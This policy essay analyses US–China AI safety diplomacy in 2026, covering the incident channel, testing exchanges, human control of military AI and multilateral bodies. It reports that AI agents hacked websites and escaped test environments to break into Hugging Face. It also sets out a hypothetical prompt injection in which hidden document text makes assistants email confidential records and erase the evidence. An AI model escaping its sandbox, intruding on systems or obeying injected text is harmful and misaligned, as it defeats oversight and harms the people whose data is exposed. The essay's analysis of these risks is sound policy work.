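An American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, helped put AI on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing. Anthropic announced it in early April but declined to release it publicly because of the cybersecurity risk. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could combine them into attacks without expert help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected Chinese models to catch up within about six to twelve months. Each government could then expect the other country's companies, or criminals using their models, to have the same abilities.

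On the flight home on 15 May, Trump told reporters that the two leaders had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". Tech Times found nothing specific from Beijing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit begins with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". That phrase covers the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan, and was used again at both later meetings.

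### Washington, September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, made the first specific proposal. According to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), he suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

Trump did not sound keen on new safeguards. Before Xi arrived, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, but said "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

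After the visit, both governments published lists of what they had agreed, and their AI items nearly match. China's Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) includes an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's list, as quoted in IANS's *US President Donald Trump and China President Xi Jinping set up crisis* (2026), has the same two items, with the next exchange "by" November. Neither list defines an incident or says when the channel will open.

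The clearest disagreement was over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "AI" in its own list.

Reports also differ on when the dialogue began. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, wrote on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* called the November talks the first. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the September talks as the first. Bessent suggested that later sessions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state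 groups.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, before the third meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's official summary, republished by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), has one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he called for the two countries to strengthen coordination, prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The summary does not mention the incident channel, testing methods, guardrails or military AI. The leaders agreed to draw up an action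 plan, but it concerns "strategic stability" between the countries in general.

The American account came a day later and was much more ambitious. Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would cover or when officials would negotiate them. Earlier that week he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so he apparently doesn't count a deal with Xi as regulation of that kind.

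On the same day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". But he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a promise that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The narrower promise could allow a general to order an attack and let a swarm of drones pick its own targets, so machines would still make many of the decisions.

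VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise to keep humans in control of military AI does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A rule that requires a human to be "involved" would not prevent that, because an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the promise would work.

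The table compares the two governments' accounts of the September and November meetings.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Known position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreement in September, next exchange by November | Agreement in September, next exchange in November | Talks in September; no clear public record of a November session apart from the summit |
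| Incident channel | Agreement in September | Agreement in September, no mention in the Shenzhen summary | Not operating in mid-November |
| Testing methods | Bessent expected an exchange | No mention in the Shenzhen summary | No published results |
| Joint guardrails | Trump announced them on 20 November | No mention in the Shenzhen summary | No published text or timetable |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent described an agreement on 20 November | A general call to keep AI under human control | No joint text |

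The leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

### What would a working incident channel need?

Suppose an American company tells an AI agent to collect shipping data. The agent reaches a Chinese port's website, finds a flaw in the login page, and starts copying files from the port's internal network. The port's engineers see an intruder working from servers in Virginia. They can't tell whether it is badly supervised software or the start of an American cyberattack.

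A similar accident has already affected Australia, a US ally. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that such a hack was not a deliberate attack.

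The governments would first have to define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Bessent's original proposal covered only incidents that could affect national security, and American officials might decide that a few shipping files don't qualify. A better definition would describe something engineers can observe, such as an agent entering a computer system in the other country without permission. It would also exclude model theft, because Washington could otherwise use the channel to repeat its complaints about distillation, and the Chinese staff might start treating American messages as propaganda.

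The port's engineers then need someone to call. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that in mid-November the two countries still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent can call He Lifeng, but neither is likely to know which company's agent is inside the port. Each government would need a named office, staffed all night by people who can read server logs and quickly reach both the AI companies and a minister. The staff would also have to answer calls from the other side. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

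A duty to notify would make the channel much more useful, because it gives meaning to silence as well as to a warning. Suppose that out of 100 intrusions by American AI agents, 80 are accidents and 20 are deliberate attacks. Attackers pretend to report an accident 10 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show what a duty changes:

- If American officials report only 20 per cent of real accidents, Beijing hears nothing about 82 intrusions, of which 18 are attacks. The chance that an unreported intrusion is an attack is 22 per cent, almost the same as for any intrusion.
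- If a duty raises reporting to 90 per cent of accidents, Beijing gets 74 reports, of which only 2 are false. A reported intrusion has less than a 3 per cent chance of being an attack, but an unreported one has a 69 per cent chance.

The second result is reassuring only if companies notice their own accidents. If the company in the example had not realised that its agent was in the port, American officials would have had nothing to report, and Beijing would have had more reason than before to suspect an attack. A reporting duty between governments therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies monitor their agents and report problems within hours.

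Beijing would also want to check the American explanation. The company could send the times and internet addresses of the agent's activity, which the port could compare with its own logs. The company could then announce that it would stop the agent at 04:10. If the intrusion ended then, the port would know that the company controlled the intruder.

That still would not prove it was an accident, since a spy agency can also stop an operation on schedule. To judge intent, Chinese investigators would want to see the agent's original instructions, which the company might consider secret and could alter before handing them over. Such checks are more useful for ending an intrusion than for proving innocence. If attackers learned to send false reports half the time, the chance that a reported intrusion in the second case was an attack would rise from less than 3 per cent to 12 per cent.

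### Could the two countries share testing methods?

China and the United States share some worries about AI. In its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a Chinese technical committee warns of models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The committee asks developers to check safety during training, but its framework is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express). China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public. Some must pass security assessments before launch, and regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms.

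In the United States, Amodei has proposed putting an independent evaluator inside each leading laboratory, with continuing access while the laboratory trains a model. Zhao stresses that this is not American regulation. Neither the United States nor China has binding rules that give outside evaluators such access, so officials could not simply compare two sets of inspection results.

The two countries could still compare testing methods. For example, an American laboratory could explain how it checks whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of being observed, without sharing the model. Sharing tests for hacking or biological weapons would be riskier, because a detailed test can reveal what a dangerous model is able to do. Chinese officials may also be cautious because Washington has used CAISI's test results to discourage other countries from choosing Chinese models. A Chinese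 laboratory that admitted a weakness in private might fear that it would appear in the next American report.

### Talks and pressure in the same month

The two policies came closest together in November 2026.

| Week | Talks | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8 November | Preparations for Shenzhen | Bessent complains that the Commerce Department has not blacklisted the cloud company Megaspeed |
| 9–15 November | Bessent sets out his hopes for the AI talks; a new US–China Board of Trade holds its first meeting | Ten countries sign the San Francisco Declaration |
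| 16–22 November | Trump and Xi meet; Trump announces joint guardrails | Washington releases its rule on renting chips abroad, and the rule takes effect on the day of the summit |
| 23–29 November | No public sign that the incident channel has opened | The Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed |

On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Yet Xi then met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and chips do not appear in China's summary of their meeting.

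The pattern was similar in May. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the United States sanctioned Chinese companies over satellite images and Iranian oil, and Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The summit still took place, and Trump talked about guardrails for AI when he returned.

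### Does rivalry prevent cooperation or encourage it?

McGuire thinks rivalry makes serious talks impossible. On 13 May, two days before that month's summit began to produce results, he wrote that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" because its priority is to catch up with the United States and get more chips. Beijing has also broken off security talks over other disputes, suspending nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

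But in November 2026 Beijing did not cancel the summit over the chip rule, although McGuire's argument suggests it would have if China had come mainly for chips. His argument holds up better for an incident channel and an exchange of tests, which have made the least visible progress. Governments can meet without trusting each other, but an incident channel requires them to admit mistakes, and a useful exchange of tests requires them to reveal weaknesses.

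Others see the rivalry as a reason to talk. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each country has a practical interest in the other's safety, since a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing could disrupt the world economy as badly as the COVID pandemic. They also cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. As both countries develop such systems faster, each faces more risk from the other's accidents.

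The governments may also want to talk for reasons unrelated to safety. Bessent said in May that the United States could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead", and Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in that lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's talk of stability as an attempt to buy time and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. If that is right, China may value the AI dialogue partly as a way to keep Trump friendly. The dialogue could then continue for as long as it helps the relationship, whether or not anyone opens the incident channel.

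Bessent says that safety and competition are separate. He told CNBC that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories must stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. The September proposal was consistent with this separation, because American officials kept chip controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

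The safety talks are still far from separate from the contest, because the same people work on both. Bessent leads the American side in talks with He Lifeng, who also negotiates on trade, and Bessent's department helped direct the writing of the November chip rule. Even if the two men agree to leave chips off the agenda, either can raise them again later.

So far, the evidence best fits the view that the two countries deliberately kept AI safety talks separate from the contest, at least at the leaders' level. It does not show that the pressure was harmless, because nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without the chip rule. If Washington had delayed the rule by a month, Chinese officials might have accepted a date for opening the channel, or they might still have been arguing about the definition of an incident.

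The Board of Trade is a rough comparison for the AI incident channel. Trump and Xi set up the board in May, it began operating in September, and it held its first formal meeting on 13 November. The AI channel was still not working that week. General hostility probably doesn't explain the delay, since it should have stalled trade talks too. Rivalry over AI could be a specific obstacle, but the two countries had agreed to the channel less than two months earlier, and trade officials already knew how to negotiate tariffs.

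Chinese officials' private requests would be more revealing. If they offer to open the channel in return for chip licences, the subjects are linked, and easing Washington's controls has become one of the conditions for cooperating on safety. If they postpone technical meetings after each new restriction but keep attending the trade ones, that would support McGuire. If talks speed up after a dangerous new model appears, whichever country made it, fear is probably a stronger motive than friendship. Mythos is one example, but it could easily be a coincidence.

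The trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it, will provide another test of Bessent's claim of separation. If the truce lapses and the AI dialogue continues, the claim will look much stronger. An AI accident would be a harder test, because one government would have to tell the other about it before knowing how the other would react.

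## What happens to safety cooperation among other countries?

Other governments still work together on AI safety, and the United States and China each take part in some of that work. Most of it is comparing test methods, commissioning scientific reports and holding conferences. None of the bodies that include both countries can require a company to fix a dangerous model or a government to warn others about one.

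### Where governments meet

| Body | Who takes part | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Member | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from all UN regions | Voted against appointing them | Favours a central role for the UN |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | Sent working-level officials | Sent its ambassador in Geneva |
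| Series of AI summits since 2023 | Governments, companies and researchers | Did not sign the 2025 Paris statement | Signed the Paris statement |
| WAICO | 37 or 38 countries | Not a member | Founder and host |

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain coordinates the network. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

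The network has published three joint tests. In the 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean staff gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the same three public benchmarks and compared the settings they used, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The second test covered safeguards in languages including Farsi, Kiswahili and Mandarin. In the third, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore led work on whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led work on cybersecurity.

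The participant lists for the two later tests include every member of the network except the United States. But the United States was still a member in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That month, the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide for outside evaluators.

Members do not have equal control over the tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's staff wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for the agent test, but there is no record that they ran a model themselves. There is no such record for Canada either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation, and either country may have chosen its role.

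The UN's scientific panel on AI presented its first report in July 2026. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. It also warned that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicising the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

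The Global Dialogue met in Geneva that month. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. An adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption and economic growth, and China's ambassador spoke about closing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments with few AI systems have an obvious reason to prioritize getting them over controlling them. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

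The summits have also moved away from safety. Britain called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, and the United States and China both signed its declaration. France held an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. The Bletchley meeting led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular evidence review chaired by Bengio. The report may have had more influence than the declarations. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in which participants said that the report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and harm to whole systems) now appear in Chinese AI law.

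One aim of WAICO's founding agreement is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In a Russian summary, the business site Klerk.ru says the organisation will help members exchange technology, coordinate national strategies, and run joint research and training. Neither account mentions joint tests of models or a duty to report incidents.

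WAICO is still taking shape. China became the first founding member to ratify the agreement in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed the department at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, so WAICO presumably didn't have one yet. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed WAICO as mostly optics. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that it can influence how countries use AI without formal authority, which is plausible if it trains many of their officials.

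### What Washington and Beijing want from global rules

President Trump restated his opposition to global regulation of AI at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes him as saying that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". The pool report used in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". If he said "robust", his objection could extend to other countries' national laws.

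American companies make most of the leading models and own most of the largest computing clusters, so a global limit would constrain them more than anyone else. Washington also distrusts the international bodies where governments would write such rules. The New Lines Institute points out that the US AI Action Plan includes an instruction to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".

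At a Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping called for AI laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. He was complaining about American technology controls, which global cooperation on Chinese terms would probably loosen. China also gains support among developing countries by offering them a say in AI rules, which the United States refuses to discuss.

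These interests don't make China's safety concerns insincere, but China also avoids some commitments. At a summit on military AI, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration on its responsible use, but China and the United States did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

Other governments are growing impatient. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at APEC that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk". On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported.

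### Separate testing standards

Each side now promotes its own testing work. The network's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), builds on an American standard, NIST AI 800-2. In the month the network completed the guide, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative in Geneva that invites organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents.

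Differences in method can greatly change a result. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts to break into a test computer. An institute that allows one attempt per task reports a success rate of 20 per cent. Another that allows ten attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, reports about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but a minister who sees only the figures might conclude that one institute is biased.

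The network's guide tells evaluators to document such choices. But it mainly covers automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the areas where disagreement would matter most for safety.

It is less clear that the coalitions are to blame. The pilot showed that even three friendly institutes had to work to make their methods comparable. The network's membership also differs from that of Pax Silica, which Canada and Kenya have not joined, and anyone in Beijing can read the American standard. Some variety is useful because institutes that all use one method can all make the same mistake. In the agent test, for instance, the models that graded answers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Different methods would do less harm than governments rejecting sound results because of who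 produced them.

### Incident reports that stay on one side

Governments and companies record AI accidents in several systems that were not designed to work together. California requires reports on four categories of risk and has coordinated its definitions with New York. The G7 has a voluntary reporting framework for companies, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classifies incidents in its own way. None of these is linked to the planned US–China incident channel.

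An accident in the spring of 2026 shows why safety cooperation matters to both coalitions. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, took over some of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, according to Robert Trager of Oxford University, writing in *Foreign Affairs* that December. Chinese and American developers both distribute their models through Hugging Face. Trager writes that the Chinese company Tencent has also found its agents hacking, so each side has experience that could help the other.

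Countries would struggle to share AI incident reports even without the rivalry between the United States and China. Companies don't like to publicise their failures, and two American states had to work to agree on a definition of an incident. The rivalry makes sharing harder by giving governments a reason to hide their own side's accidents and publicise the other's.

### Pressure to regulate lightly

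Signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement have already endorsed light regulation, and Washington offers its own policy as an example. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, and ruled out compulsory licensing. According to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to the best American models. A government that wants this reassurance might hesitate to impose rules that American companies dislike.

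American pressure may have strengthened European opposition to the EU's AI Act, but it didn't start it. The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June, and in July it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, though the transparency rules took effect on schedule in August. But the European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, before Pax Silica existed, and European companies had complained about the law for years. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation in Europe and 16 per cent were considering giving up AI development or moving abroad.

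The effect could be greater in countries with less bargaining power than the EU, such as Malaysia and Indonesia, which signed trade agreements with the United States that also cover new digital deals.

### Faster releases to win users

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a US–China race could lead to "a race to the bottom" on safety practices and regulation. An example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 3 to 1 per cent, and the accident would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The extra month is then worth $200 million to society as a whole but only $20 million to the developer. If the delay would lose the developer $50 million in sales to a rival, it has a financial reason to release the model now.

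Competition for foreign markets increases that $50 million figure, especially if early customers stay for years. Governments can add to the pressure by treating each new user abroad as a national victory.

Rendall and colleagues, however, argue from incentives and do not measure how long companies test their models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry. Developers also sometimes wait to release a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and some Chinese companies have begun to release their models in stages, though for commercial reasons. The incentive is real, but there is no good evidence of how much the contest for third countries in particular has shortened testing.

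### Stronger security in data centres

American deals can also make AI safer. Every package in the US export programme must cover security, and G42 had to accept technical controls and monitoring to get its chips. These measures make it harder to steal a model or use a large cluster secretly. The State Department is also offering grants for a system to verify the origin of chips and other goods in transit, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. Without American pressure, some buyers would probably have spent less on security.

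A secure data centre can still run an unsafe model. According to the New Lines Institute, a university in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, trained it on American hardware and runs it in data centres operated by G42. Guards and access controls there protect the chips, but they don't fix any flaw the model may have inherited from Qwen. Strict secrecy can even hinder safety work if it stops engineers from showing a fault to outsiders.

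Better security is still the contest's best-documented safety benefit, because the deals include specific duties that someone can check. These duties mainly reduce theft and misuse by outsiders, and do much less to prevent accidents.

### One flaw, two models

Suppose Kazakhstan's AI ministry runs one office assistant on a closed American model and another on Qwen. Its engineers discover that a line of hidden text in an ordinary document makes either assistant email confidential records to a stranger and then delete the evidence. Kazakhstan belongs to both coalitions, so it should be well placed to warn everyone.

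| Whom it could tell | How that would help | What could stop the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The American developer | It can correct the model for all its customers at once | It may keep the flaw quiet |
| Alibaba | It can release a corrected version | It cannot change copies that people have already downloaded |
| CAISI, the US testing centre | It can check the flaw and alert American companies | Beijing may dismiss its warning as propaganda |
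| WAICO's secretariat | It can contact dozens of governments | It has no known procedure for alerts |
| The network of AI institutes | Its members can test other models for the same flaw | Kazakhstan is not a member, and the network mainly shares methods |
| The United Nations | It can reach every government | The panel reports once a year, and the next dialogue is in May 2027 |

Pax Silica is missing from the table because its proposed working group on AI security had no timetable in November, and Kazakhstan did not sign the declaration that led to it.

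The ministry would first have to decide how much to reveal, because anyone who receives the hidden text can use it to attack the assistants as well as to fix them. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has suggested that evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold details that would help someone misuse a model. The ministry could similarly send the text privately to the two developers and publish a short warning against letting either assistant open outside documents and send email in the same session.

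Politics would complicate even reporting a flaw in a model. If Kazakhstan gave WAICO the details of a flaw in an American model, the State Department might treat that as substantive engagement with a rival project, and Kazakhstan is waiting for up to 100,000 American chips. If it told only CAISI, Beijing might suspect it of supplying material for the American campaign against Chinese models. The safest choice for Kazakh officials might be to fix their own systems without reporting the flaw.

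If other countries did warn about a faulty AI model, sending the same message to the US and Chinese governments at the same time would make it harder for either to complain. Some users would still miss the warning. A hospital in Abu Dhabi that used K2 Think, for example, might ignore a warning about Qwen because it didn't know that K2 Think was built on Qwen. A useful warning would therefore need to list the models built on the faulty one, and nobody keeps a complete list.

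### Proposals open to both coalitions

In 2024, before either coalition existed, scientists proposed a broad approach in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. States would prepare together for AI emergencies and fund research into verifying developers' safety claims. Verification is the hard part because an inspector who sees enough of a model to check it may also learn how to copy it.

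Trager sees little hope for now of a binding US–China treaty on the pace of AI development. He makes a more modest proposal for a dedicated international standards body, modelled partly on those in global finance. The finance bodies generally set standards that national regulators then put into effect, so Washington could join a similar body for AI without giving a UN agency power over American companies. Trump might still call that globalist regulation. And if the body admitted only countries with advanced AI industries, most of WAICO's members would have no say.

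Middle powers could also act as go-betweens. Tran argues that when two rivals cannot verify each other's claims, a country that both trust can gain influence by certifying and auditing AI systems. Singapore is a strong candidate technically because it has led joint tests in the network. But it is also a founder of Pax Silica, so a Chinese company might not want to show it an unreleased model. The go-between would also need its own computers and access to the models, or it would depend on the companies it was auditing.

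Adan and colleagues want to change joint tests so that each participant has direct access to the models, leads at least part of the work and is free to publish separately. These changes would help a country like Kenya repeat a test when a new version of a model comes out. They would also raise costs and give more people access to sensitive tests, which would make joint testing harder to extend to both coalitions.

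In October 2026 China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. If it joined, the Commission would belong to both groups, as Kazakhstan does, and the State Department would have to apply its rule to a much more powerful partner. Europe could ask for incident reporting in WAICO as a member, but its membership would also lend Beijing prestige before WAICO had shown any safety work.

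Smaller agreements look more achievable. Tanner and colleagues report that participants doubted the UN could produce much without US–China cooperation on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. A shared list of emergency contacts and a standard one-page warning would be a start. Neither would require a government to reveal its models, accept foreign inspectors or agree on how strictly to regulate. Officials could still ignore a warning or send a false one, so recipients would need their own engineers to test the claim. Many of the poorer members of both coalitions don't have such engineers.
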